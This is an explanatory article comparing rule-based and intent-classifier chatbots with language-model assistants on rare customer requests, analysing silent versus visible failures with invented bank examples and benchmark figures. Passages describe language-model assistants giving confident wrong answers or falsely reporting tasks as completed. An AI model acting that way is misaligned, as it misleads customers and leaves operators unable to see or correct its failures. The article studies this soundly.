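# Do language models handle rare requests better than older chatbots, or hide their failures?

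## How does each kind of chatbot deal with a request it has rarely seen?

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Companies use chatbots mainly for customer service, to answer questions and do small jobs such as resetting a password or locking a lost card. The first chatbots, in the 1960s, ran on hand-written rules. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) says that task-based systems, which can do things like book a flight, came into wide commercial use around 2010. Most of these rely on an intent classifier, a trained model that assigns each message to one of a fixed list of request types ("intents"), each tied to a scripted response or action. Companies are now replacing both rule-based and intent-based chatbots with assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude.

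A few kinds of customer request, such as those about balances, passwords and lost cards, are common and make up the head. The long tail is the many other kinds that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of traffic. People who build chatbots by hand cover the head first, so a change of technology could matter most in the tail.

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's chatbot, "My father died in March. Can you move the standing order for his allotment out of his account and into mine?" (A standing order is an instruction to pay a fixed sum at regular intervals.) A branch clerk would understand this immediately, but few customers in a given month will send a request that combines a death, a payment and two accounts with different owners. The best response is probably to transfer the customer to the bank's bereavement team, or to explain accurately what the bank needs before it can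 act.

A chatbot can fail to handle a request visibly or silently. In a visible failure, the system signals the problem with an "I don't understand", an error message or a handoff to staff, and the operator can count these events. In a silent failure, the system gives what looks like a normal answer or reports the task as completed, and the log looks like that of a success. Abstention means declining to answer, saying that one does not know, or handing over to a person. It is sometimes the right response, especially to an out-of-scope request, which is one the builders never set the system up to handle.

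Rare requests and out-of-scope requests overlap but are not the same. NICE's *Intents in Bot Builder*, a guide to contact-centre software, gives the example of a bot whose customers regularly ask for a balance check that nobody has configured. That request is common but out of scope. The standing-order request is rare, and it is in scope only if the bank has built support for it.

### Rules and keywords

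Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, set out the basic design of a rule-based chatbot. The program scans a message from left to right for keywords, some of which have a rank, and keeps the highest-ranking one. Each keyword has templates. The template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, matches "It seems that you hate me" and splits it into four parts. A second rule puts the third part, "hate", into a stock phrase to print "What makes you think I hate you". If the message contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a "content-free remark" or brings back something from earlier in the conversation. In the terms of *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), every script needs a null template for when nothing else matches.

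ELIZA would lose the standing-order request. After finding a keyword, the program deletes everything that follows the next full stop. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist and had stock replies about family, so "My father died in March." would probably draw a question about the family, and the sentence about the payment would disappear. The customer would see no error, so even the first chatbot could fail silently. Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, which leaves the speaker with a "sense of being heard and understood".

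Commercial rules work on the same principle. Jurafsky and Martin give a pattern for an alarm clock that matches wordings such as "set an alarm" or "get me up". A bank's rule for the words "standing order" would start the script for changing a standing order even if the customer wrote that the account holder had died, because the word "died" has no effect unless somebody has written a rule for it. If no rule matches, the customer gets the fallback, which is either a scripted "I don't understand" reply or a handoff.

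### Intent classifiers and thresholds

An intent classifier uses examples instead of patterns. The builder lists the intents and writes or collects sample messages for each. Google Cloud advises at least 10 to 20 samples per intent for Dialogflow CX, its chatbot-building product. A model learns from these samples to match new wordings to the right intent, so "Get a pizza" can match an intent whose only listed example is "I want pizza".

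In the typical design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the message passes through a neural network that produces a raw score *z* for every intent on the list. A function called the softmax then turns the raw scores into fractions that add up to one. With *K* intents, the score of intent *k* is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The system runs the script for the highest-scoring intent if its score is at or above a threshold, τ. Otherwise, it runs the fallback.

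Suppose the standing-order message scores 0.46 for "change a standing order", 0.30 for "report a death" and 0.15 for "transfer money", with the remaining 0.09 spread over the rest of the list. With a threshold of 0.40, the bot starts the script for changing a standing order and asks for the new amount and date, as if the customer owned the account. With a threshold of 0.51, it replies that it did not understand. Raising the threshold in a settings menu makes a silent failure visible without changing the classifier.

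Real confidence thresholds fall in this range. NICE's *Fallback and Safety Nets* gives a default of 40%. According to NICE's *Set Up NLU and Action Fallback*, that threshold applies to the bot's choice of its next action, while a separate one applies to the user's intent. Both are adjustable. Google Cloud's developer documentation gives a default of 0.3 for Dialogflow CX. The Bank of Montreal set its assistant to fall back whenever confidence dropped below 51%, according to UX Content Collective's *Planning for failure*, written by a designer who worked on the assistant.

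Some products ask the user to confirm when they are only moderately sure of a match. Cognigy's *Thresholds* describes two cut-offs, 0.4 and 0.2 by default. If a customer asks to book a flight and the matching intent scores 0.5, the conversation proceeds. At 0.3 the bot asks "Did you mean to book a flight?", and at 0.1 it replies "I'm not sure what you mean." The builder has to write a confirmation question for each intent. Without one, the software treats any score above 0.2 as confirmed.

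These numbers are not comparable between products. A softmax score measures how well one intent fits compared with the others on the list, so the scores for an out-of-scope message still add up to 100% even though none of the intents fit. Amazon's Lex, the platform under the Bank of Montreal's assistant, also returns a relative score, which may change as Amazon improves the product, according to AWS's *nluIntentConfidence*. A bot whose operator tuned its threshold last year may therefore behave somewhat differently today.

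When a request scores below the threshold, the bot can turn the customer away even though it has the right script. The Bank of Montreal's assistant had an intent for locking a card, but it treated "freeze", "lock" and "cancel" as different requests and withheld the correct answer when the score was below the threshold. Customers saw "I didn't understand. Try asking your question a bit differently." and could see it again on the next attempt. By contrast, Microsoft's guide to Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, describes a traditional chatbot that asks for a rephrasing twice and then passes the customer to a member of staff.

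A developer's question on Amazon's support forum, *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, describes a case similar to the standing-order one. The developer built an insurance bot with one intent and one example, "I want my husband's name removed from the policy", then tested it with a longer message that first mentioned the husband had died of covid. The right intent scored 0.78, above the default threshold of 0.4, but the bot still fell back. Nobody answered the question, so the cause remains unknown. A clerk would have easily understood the longer message, though this is a single test of a barely trained bot.

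A bot whose confidence is above the threshold can still match a request to the wrong item on its list. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues give the example of a personal-finance bot that receives two out-of-scope questions. It answers one with a fallback message, but mistakes the other for a request on its list and gives an unrelated response. They consider the wrong match the worse error because a fallback at least prompts the user to try again or explains what the bot can do.

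Builders can reduce both errors, but they have to anticipate the requests that cause them. NICE recommends creating intents for requests the bot can't serve, so that it can tell the customer "I can't do a balance check yet" and offer a transfer. Google Cloud lets builders list phrases that should not match any intent. For example, a hotel bot's list might include "I'd like to buy a book about rooms", which resembles "I'd like to book a room". But if a builder blocks "international calling" to keep it from matching an intent about international travel, the phrase won't match an intent about international calling either.

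Developers can also use visible failures to improve the chatbot. Dialogflow analyses the messages that matched nothing and suggests new intents or further examples, and Microsoft tells builders to track such messages for the same purpose. Someone still has to write a set of examples and a script for each new intent, and Copilot Studio allows at most 1,000 topics (its name for scripted conversations) per agent. Few banks will therefore ever write a script for a request as rare as one about a dead father's allotment.

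### Language-model assistants

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large and varied collection of text. After this stage, it does little except continue text. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico compares how two versions of one small model respond to the same message from somebody overwhelmed with work. The version with only pretraining continues the message like any other text, because nothing in its training marked the message as one side of a conversation. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on people's judgements of its answers. This teaches it to treat a message as part of a conversation, and also shapes when it answers and when it declines.

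A company that adopts such a model gives it written instructions, often with passages retrieved from the company's own documents by a search, and describes the tools it can use, such as a function that looks up an account. Builders specify each tool's operation, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, and the model's output determines whether and when to use it. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The industry calls a system an agent when it can work through several such steps towards a goal.

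In the older mode of Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a topic, or scripted conversation, starts when the customer's message resembles one of its trigger phrases. In the newer mode, according to Microsoft's comparison of the two, the language model selects topics and actions by their names and descriptions. It makes a plan, takes missing details from the last ten turns of conversation and asks the customer about anything still unclear. Microsoft warns that the agent may select the wrong action.

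With the standing-order message, the model has the bank's instructions, perhaps a retrieved page on bereavement, and perhaps a tool for amending payments. It then generates a reply piece by piece. If *c* stands for all that material and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the pieces of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

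Nothing in this expression corresponds to the threshold τ, so the model has no "no match" branch. It might write "I can't change that here, but I can put you through to the bereavement team", give plausible step-by-step directions that don't match the bank's procedure, or call the payments tool. It abstains only if training and context have made that response likely. Accordingly, the first technique in Anthropic's advice to builders, *Reduce hallucinations*, is to give the model explicit permission to say "I don't know".

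The old fallback branch can stop running when a chatbot uses a language model. A Microsoft support note describes agents that no longer start the "unknown intent" topic when a question matches nothing, because they answer from the language model's general knowledge instead. The note recommends turning off that setting. Duckhorn (2025), a builder writing on Microsoft's question forum, found that the newer mode answered from the documents she had supplied without triggering any topic, including the fallback. *LLM Fallback*, from the German vendor BOTfriends, says that the fallback used to be a fixed path in the software, whereas builders today often just write instructions for what the agent should do when a case is unclear.

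A builder can restore this branch in a language-model assistant. For example, a bank can put a classifier in front of the model, block answers when the document search finds nothing, or require a person's approval before any payment changes. Older systems can use pretraining too. The typical classifier that Jurafsky and Martin describe processes the message with a pretrained language model before computing scores, so it may also represent "passed away" and "died" as close in meaning. But it can only use this to choose among the intents on its list, while the assistant can compose a reply that no builder wrote.

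That freedom is the reason to expect language models to help with rare requests. Their training text is likely to include advice on settling an estate, explanations of standing orders and letters from bereaved families to their banks. To predict such text, a model has to learn some of the connections, for instance that a death affects who may give instructions on an account. No one at the bank needs to have anticipated a request that involves both a death and a standing order. Pretraining is much less likely to have covered the bank's own current procedure, which the model has to get from its instructions, documents or tools.

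### The two claims

One side argues that broad pretraining lets language models handle rare requests about as well as common ones. A language model doesn't need examples of each kind of request, so it can help many of the customers whom older chatbots answered with "I don't understand". Botpress, a vendor that has dropped intent classifiers, argues that pretrained models interpret requests correctly without specific examples and handle new topics without retraining.

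The other side holds that the new systems mainly hide their failures. Where a classifier would have given a fallback response, a language model gives a fluent wrong answer or falsely reports a task as done, and neither the customer nor the company finds out. BOTfriends, which sells language-model agents, says a confident false answer is more dangerous than an admitted limit.

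## Can both claims be true at once?

Both claims can be true, because one is about how often a chatbot fails and the other is about what its failures look like. Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues write in *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) that systems built wholly on a language model can "handle the long tail of queries that were not anticipated during development". They make this claim in their review of earlier work and do not test it in their own experiments, which use two datasets of ordinary service requests. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, made both points about newer language models in 2024. He told *Nature* that they answer almost everything, which means "more correct, but also more incorrect", according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*.

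Engineers have long classified failures by whether the system warns its users, and separately by how much harm they do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) makes this distinction and uses "unsignaled" for a failure without a warning. It uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is nearly the opposite of a chatbot's fluent wrong answer.

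### Failure rate and silent share

To compare two chatbots, sort their requests into frequency bands, which are groups of request types that occur about equally often. The head and the tail will do as a start. For each band *b*, let *w* be its share of traffic and *e* the failure rate, meaning the fraction of its requests on which the system fails. Let *s* be the silent share, the fraction of those failures that are silent. Out of *N* requests, the numbers of silent and visible failures are

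$$S = N\sum_b w_b\,e_b\,s_b \qquad\text{and}\qquad V = N\sum_b w_b\,e_b\,(1-s_b)$$

A handoff counts as a failure only if the system should have dealt with the request itself. Transferring the customer with the dead father's standing order to the bereavement team would be a success. An operator who counted every handoff as a failure would overstate a cautious bot's failure rate and understate the share of its failures that are silent.

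Flattening the difference between common and rare requests means lowering the ratio of *e* in the tail to *e* in the head, and hiding failures means raising *s*. Neither change implies the other. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models each answered 38.8% of questions correctly. One gave wrong answers to 30% and the other to about 59%, and they abstained on the rest. Their failure rates were therefore identical, but their silent shares were about 49% and 96%. A table in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* includes a similar pair, with failure rates of 78% and 76% and silent shares of about 33% and 99%.

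### An invented example

Suppose a bank replaces its intent-based chatbot with a language-model assistant. The bank's customers send it 100,000 requests a year, and 20,000 of them are rare. All the numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Tail requests only | Old bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 60% | 20% |
| Silent share | 40% | 90% |
| All failures | 12,000 | 4,000 |
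| Visible failures | 7,200 | 400 |
| Silent failures | 4,800 | 3,600 |

The new bot has two thirds fewer failures than the old one and a quarter fewer silent failures, but nine in ten of its failures are silent. An advocate and a critic of the new bot could therefore both quote this table accurately.

Whether the new bot has also narrowed the relative gap between rare and common requests depends on how often it fails on common ones. If both bots fail on 5% of common requests, the failure rate on rare requests drops from 12 times the rate on common ones to 4 times. But if the new bot fails on only 1% of common requests, the ratio rises from 12 to 20, even though the new bot is better at both kinds of request. A customer with a rare request presumably cares about the new bot's 20% failure rate on such requests, not the ratio.

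Anyone who judges the bot by counting fallbacks would see visible failures drop from 7,200 to 400, a fall of 94%, when total failures fell by 67%. The count also becomes a poor guide to the total when most failures are silent. If 90% are silent, 400 visible failures imply 4,000 altogether, but if 95% are silent, they imply 8,000.

### Weak and strong forms of the hiding claim

The claim that language models hide their failures has a weak form, that a larger share of their failures is silent, and a strong form, that they have more silent failures in total. In the example, only the weak form is true.

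The weak form is easy to satisfy. If the bank had kept its old bot and written enough new scripts to fix 6,000 of the 7,200 visible failures, the silent share would have doubled from 40% to 80% with no additional wrong answers. A rise in the silent share can therefore come from improvement alone, and by itself it is weak evidence that a new system has turned fallbacks into confident errors.

Researchers use the name "hallucination rate" for both quantities, which can make published figures hard to interpret. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives *e* times *s*, the quantity in the strong form. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI memory in healthcare, divides wrong answers by all failures, which gives *s*. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, uses a measure close to *s* but includes partly correct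 answers in the denominator. In the invented example, the "hallucination rate" in the tail falls from 24% to 18% by the first definition and rises from 40% to 90% by the second. A model can also fail more often than another but give fewer wrong answers. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers.

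For the strong form to hold within a band, *e* times *s* has to be larger for the new system than for the old one. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}} > \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. Silent failures would increase only if the new bot failed on more than 0.44 times 60%, or about 27%, of tail requests. It fails on 20%, so there are fewer silent failures than before.

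The result depends heavily on what share of the old bot's failures were silent. If that share had been 10% instead of 40%, the break-even failure rate would be below 7%, and the new bot would have tripled the number of silent failures, from 1,200 to 3,600. The new bot's silent share matters much less. Even if all its failures were silent, the break-even would only fall from 27% to 24%. If the old chatbots had said "I don't understand" every time they failed, their silent share would be zero, and a single silent failure by a new system would make the strong form true.

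### What a silent failure costs

More silent failures could still be a price worth paying for far fewer visible ones. Let *c*ᵥ be the average cost of a visible failure and *c*ₛ that of a silent one. If silent failures have increased and visible ones have decreased, the new system is worse overall only if

$$\frac{c_s}{c_v} > \frac{V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}$$

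Suppose the new bot fails on 30% of tail requests instead of 20%, with the same silent share of 90%. It then has 5,400 silent failures, 600 more than the old bot, and 600 visible failures, 6,600 fewer. The bank is worse off only if a silent failure costs more than 11 times as much as a visible one. That figure is sensitive to the failure rate:

| New bot's failure rate in the tail | Visible failures | Silent failures | New bot is worse if a silent failure costs more than |
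|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 3,600 | never worse, since both numbers fall |
| 27% | 540 | 4,860 | 111 times a visible one |
| 30% | 600 | 5,400 | 11 times |
| 40% | 800 | 7,200 | 2.7 times |
| 60% | 1,200 | 10,800 | the same as a visible one |

Whether 11 is a high or a low bar depends on the request. A fallback takes up some of the customer's time and perhaps leads to a phone call to the bank. A wrong answer about a branch's opening hours causes a wasted trip, which is not much worse. Redirecting a payment from a dead man's account without authority could lead to a refund, a complaint and a dispute with the other heirs. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if its harm is similar in cost to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. A few catastrophic failures can dominate the average cost, so a bank should estimate costs separately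 for requests that move money and requests for information.

By contrast, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, left severity out of their classification of failures in the software that routes requests to language models, because they think detectability almost entirely determines it. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and the opening-hours example is a silent failure that does little harm. Operators also cannot assume that severe failures will be easy to notice. In tests of language-model agents, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that detection depended on how visible a fault was, not how severe it was.

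An operator who thinks silent failures are very expensive also has an option besides keeping the old bot, which is to make the new one abstain more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the rule for when to answer. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

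$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Compared with abstaining, a correct answer saves the bank the cost of a visible failure, *c*ᵥ, and a wrong answer adds *c*ₛ − *c*ᵥ. *L* is therefore *c*ₛ/*c*ᵥ − 1. If a silent failure costs 11 times as much as a visible one, *L* is 10 and the bot should answer only when it is more than about 91% likely to be right. If a silent failure costs only twice as much, the threshold is 50%. Kalai and colleagues stress that the right penalty depends on the setting, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

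A bot that abstains more often will also withhold some correct answers. When Kalai and colleagues had four leading models abstain whenever two of their own answers disagreed, the models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Suppose a similar check on the invented new bot, at its original failure rate of 20%, blocks half of its 3,600 silent failures and a tenth of its 16,000 correct answers. Its failure rate rises to 28%, and the silent share of its failures drops from 90% to 32%. The bank then has 1,800 fewer silent failures and 3,400 more visible ones, which is worthwhile if a silent failure does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a visible one. Differences between two chatbots therefore partly reflect how readily their builders have set them to answer.

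### What happens as the team fixes failures

Visible failures also help builders decide what to add next. AWS's *Updating Utterances* describes how an older version of Amazon Lex lists unrecognised messages and how often the bot received each one, so a team can start with the gap that affects the most customers. Microsoft advises teams using Copilot Studio to separate messages that an existing topic should have caught from those that justify a new topic.

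Silent failures mostly don't appear in these lists. AWS's *AnalyticsUtteranceMetricResult* defines a "missed" message as one that Lex failed to recognise, so a message that Lex matched to the wrong intent presumably counts as "detected". In Copilot Studio, a generated answer can replace the fallback, so a question that gets a wrong answer may never reach the fallback list.

The team can still find out what customers are asking. Microsoft's *Analyze user questions by theme (preview)* describes a tool that groups the questions the agent generated answers to. A bank could learn from it that bereavement questions are more common than it thought, but someone would still have to check whether the answers were right.

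Pandey and Singh argue that silent failures persist because monitoring catches only the loud ones, which then get fixed. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reports something similar from a personal-assistant agent in daily use. The agent's automated governance checks prevented none of 15 incidents in advance, but blocked 87% of repeats once somebody had found the problems. This is one researcher's account of one system, though it fits the idea that noticing a failure is often harder than preventing its return.

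The effect can change which bot is better in the long run. Suppose the bank's team halves the number of visible failures every year and never finds a silent one. The old bot's 12,000 tail failures fall to 8,400 after one year and 5,700 after three, but never below the 4,800 that are silent. The new bot starts at 4,000, so it stays ahead. If only 10% of the old bot's failures were silent, its total would fall from 12,000 to 3,900 after two years and 2,550 after three. The new bot would then be behind, with 3,650 failures after three years, because few of its failures are visible enough to be fixed.

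The comparison favors the old bot by assuming that its visible failures halve every year and that nobody ever reads a sample of the new bot's conversations. The old bot's failures would probably fall more slowly, because each new script is likely to cover a rarer kind of request than the one before.

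## Did intent classifiers fail visibly, and do language models do better?

People who say language models hide their failures assume that older chatbots showed theirs. That matters because a new bot can much more easily add silent failures if the old one had few. Since at least 2019, researchers have measured how well intent classifiers reject messages they can't serve, and the classifiers have mostly done badly.

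### What older classifiers let through

The best-known test is CLINC150, a dataset that Larson and colleagues released in 2019. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 messages for 150 request types, from bank transfers to jokes, and 1,200 out-of-scope messages such as "how are my sports teams doing". The researchers trained several classifiers and measured out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope messages that a system rejects. The system assigns each of the rest to one of its request types, so it fails silently.

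The most accurate classifier used BERT, an early pretrained language model, which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. It chose the right type for 96% of in-scope messages but, with a confidence threshold, rejected only 52% of out-of-scope ones. When it was trained on 100 out-of-scope examples instead, it rejected 40%. Google's Dialogflow rejected 27% with a threshold and 14% with the training examples. Rasa, an open-source toolkit, rejected the most out-of-scope messages, but it still missed a third of them after training on 250 out-of-scope examples.

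Intent classifiers also struggled with messages from real customers. For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that people sent to three live chatbots, run by a mattress seller, a seller of fitness supplements and a gaming company. During a Covid lockdown, some of the mattress seller's customers asked how it could still deliver, a question the chatbot's builders had not covered. All four chatbot platforms in the study matched "Covid19 how can you deliver" to the script for checking whether the company delivers to a given postcode. Most of the platforms gave many out-of-scope messages high confidence scores. The exception was Microsoft's LUIS, whose lower confidence also reduced its accuracy on in-scope messages.

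A higher threshold makes more of these errors visible, but few builders changed it. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM chatbot platform with more than 10,000 customers, where only a small fraction of designers tried to tune the default threshold of 0.2. Businesses judged their bots by containment, the share of conversations that never go to staff. A fallback that ends in a handoff lowers containment, but a wrong answer that makes the customer give up may not, so builders had little reason to raise the threshold.

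Tuning would have helped only partly. Across several public datasets, Qian and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of in-scope messages. A standard classifier then also accepted 44% of out-of-scope messages, and IBM's improved method accepted 27%. Out-of-scope messages were harder to catch when they concerned a topic the bot covered. If a bank has built nothing for bereavement, the request about a dead father's standing order is one of these harder messages, because most of its words also occur in ordinary standing-order requests.

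Classifiers also struggle with in-scope requests that are worded unusually. For each request type in CLINC150, *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2020) picked out the five test messages least similar to the training examples. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 97.0% on all messages to 88.4% on these. With only five training examples per type, it fell from 86.3% to 70.8%. A builder is likely to have few examples of a rare request, so the five-example figures are probably a better guide to how classifiers handle rare requests.

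### The same messages, old and new

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, August 2026) directly compares a language model with intent classifiers. The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Rodrigues and Vas used it "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt listed the request types and allowed the answer "out of scope" but contained no example messages. They compared it mainly with RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 15,250 labelled messages. They also tested a word-count baseline, which weighs single words and word pairs and has no pretraining, and a system that compares each message with the most similar training examples.

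On the 5,500 test messages of CLINC150, 1,000 of them out of scope, RoBERTa was right 89.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.3 to 89.9) and Claude 88.5% (87.7 to 89.3). That difference could easily be chance. The word-count baseline scored 80.9% and the similarity system 75.1%. But RoBERTa and Claude made different kinds of mistake:

| | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 |
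|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Word-count baseline | 90.7% | 36.4% | 51.7% |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a system's rejections that were correct. RoBERTa's recall is very close to the 59% that Larson and colleagues got from BERT in 2019 with 250 out-of-scope training examples, so one bad training run is unlikely to explain it.

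The language model, Claude, did much worse on ATIS, an older dataset of questions about air travel. It scored 84.1% on the 893 test messages, against 95.9% for RoBERTa, a gap of 11.8 points (9.2 to 14.4). Even the word-count baseline scored 95.2%. About 71% of the messages ask about flights, so Rodrigues and Vas also report macro-F1, which weights rare and common request types equally. On that measure, Claude scored 42.4, RoBERTa 63.1 and the word-count baseline 68.0. Claude therefore trailed by more when rare types counted equally, the opposite of what its advocates would predict.

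Part of the reason is that ATIS has compound labels such as "flight+airfare", and Claude often returned plausible combinations that were not the official ones. This is a quirk of the dataset, but a company's own list of request types may have similar quirks. The rare types have only about 260 test messages in total, so the macro-F1 scores are less precise than the accuracy figures.

Claude's advantage was greatest when the list of request types changed. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 types in CLINC150 between two imaginary apps, 75 each, and trained RoBERTa only on the first app. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other, because it could not output a label it had never trained on. Claude received the list for each app and scored 94.3% on the first and 93.9% on the second.

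The 0% follows from the design of the test, and a company would not leave its classifier in that state. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, RoBERTa reached 86.3% across all 150 types after 33 minutes of training on one graphics processor, with five examples of each type. A language model mainly saves the work of writing those examples. The saving is modest for common requests, but for hundreds of rare ones it may determine whether anyone adds them.

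Rodrigues and Vas also turned 120 messages into synthetic speech, added noise and had a speech recogniser transcribe it. At the highest noise level, the transcripts had an error rate of 29%. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, and the word-count baseline's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. They did not test RoBERTa this way, so the results show only that Claude classifies garbled messages more accurately than a system with no pretraining. Claude was also slower, taking a median of 981 milliseconds per message against RoBERTa's 2.4.

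### Counting the silent errors

Rodrigues and Vas don't report silent errors, but their figures are enough to calculate them. A system that chooses from a list makes a silent error when it assigns the wrong type to an in-scope message or accepts an out-of-scope one. Rejecting an in-scope message is a visible failure.

Recall is in the table, and precision follows from recall *R* and F1 score *F*:

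$$P = \frac{F R}{2R - F}$$

For Claude, this gives 0.850 × 0.856 / (1.712 − 0.850), or 84.4%. Claude correctly rejected 856 of the 1,000 out-of-scope messages. If those were 84.4% of its rejections, it rejected about 1,014 messages in total, including 158 of the 4,500 in-scope messages, or 3.5%. Claude got 10.8% of in-scope messages wrong, so in the other 7.3% its error was to assign the wrong type.

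The same steps give RoBERTa a precision of 98.2%. It wrongly rejected only 11 in-scope messages, or 0.2% of them. Its in-scope error rate was 4.0%, so it silently mislabelled 3.8% of in-scope messages.

| Out of 5,500 test messages | Claude | RoBERTa | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope, wrong type (silent) | 328 | 169 | 374 |
| Out-of-scope, accepted (silent) | 144 | 419 | 636 |
| In-scope, rejected (visible) | 158 | 11 | 44 |
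| Silent share of all failures | 75% | 98% | 96% |

On this test, nearly all of the older systems' failures were silent, while the language model too often labeled customer requests "out of scope" when it could have handled them. This is the opposite of the usual account of the two technologies.

The totals depend on the mix of messages, and 18% of these were out of scope. If *q* is the out-of-scope share of a company's traffic, Claude makes fewer silent errors than RoBERTa when

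$$0.073(1-q) + 0.144q < 0.038(1-q) + 0.419q$$

This simplifies to *q* > 0.035/0.310, or about 11%. With no out-of-scope traffic, Claude would make 73 silent errors per 1,000 messages and RoBERTa 38. At 10%, Claude would make 80 and RoBERTa 76. At 40%, Claude would make 101 and RoBERTa 190.

Claude made fewer silent errors of both kinds than the word-count baseline, so companies whose old bot resembles that baseline don't need to know what share of their messages is out of scope. Some older commercial bots probably resemble it. In the 2019 tests, Dialogflow got about 92% of in-scope messages right and rejected 29% of out-of-scope ones after training on 250 out-of-scope examples, close to the baseline's 91% and 36%.

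Published data from live chatbots suggest that out-of-scope shares above 11% are common. In the HINT3 test data, 42% of the mattress seller's messages were out of scope, as were 54% of the supplement seller's and 72% of the gaming company's. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers counted any message in mixed languages or a non-Latin script as out of scope. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) used two sets of messages from an Amazon shopping assistant, of which 27% and 10% were out of scope. The researchers assembled these sets for experiments, so they may not match the assistant's everyday traffic either.

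The 11% figure is also fragile because it depends on how cautious RoBERTa was. RoBERTa learned from examples which messages to reject, and Rodrigues and Vas do not describe any additional confidence threshold. It hardly ever rejected a valid request, so an operator could have made it much more cautious and still turned away fewer customers than Claude did. If, for example, a threshold cut its accepted out-of-scope messages from 41.9% to 25% and its silent in-scope errors from 3.8% to 3%, the break-even would rise from 11% to about 29%.

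There are also better classifiers than plain RoBERTa. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) trained a compact one on artificial out-of-scope examples. They made these by blending the internal representations of two different request types and by adding unrelated questions. They report F1 scores on out-of-scope messages 8% to 20% higher than those of recent competing classifiers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and was given no examples, so a larger model or a few sample messages would probably have narrowed its deficit on in-scope requests. But it may also have had an unfair advantage, since CLINC150 has been public since 2019 and could be in its training data. The comparison is good evidence that classifiers often failed silently, but weaker evidence about how any particular company's new bot compares with its old one.

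### Other models, other results

Language models do not generally match Claude's good out-of-scope recall. In 2024, Arora and colleagues tested seven models from the Claude and Mistral families on six datasets. They gave the models descriptions of each request type and, where it helped, similar examples. The models' average out-of-scope recall ranged from 25% to 64%. SetFit, a small fine-tuned classifier, averaged 38%, or 49% after extra training on deliberately garbled messages.

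The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. On the gaming company's messages, plain SetFit rejected 80% of out-of-scope requests, while the best of the seven language models rejected 60%. On one set of Amazon shopping queries, SetFit rejected 2% and the best language model rejected 62%. On questions from a product forum, which differed from the training data, SetFit rejected none and no language model rejected more than 27%.

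To find out why, Arora and colleagues wrote messages for 20 narrow request types and merged some of the types into broader ones. As the types got broader or the list got longer, the language models got worse at recognising out-of-scope messages, and their performance dropped more than SetFit's. A bank that can't list every rare request might create one broad type called "account changes", and a language model would then probably accept more requests that the bank can't serve.

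*Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used harder out-of-scope messages. The researchers hid some of the request types in three public datasets, including CLINC150, from the systems and used messages of those types as the unknown requests. These were therefore often close in topic to the known ones. Four open language models and three classifiers had five examples of each known type, and the researchers compared the majority verdict of the language models with that of the classifiers.

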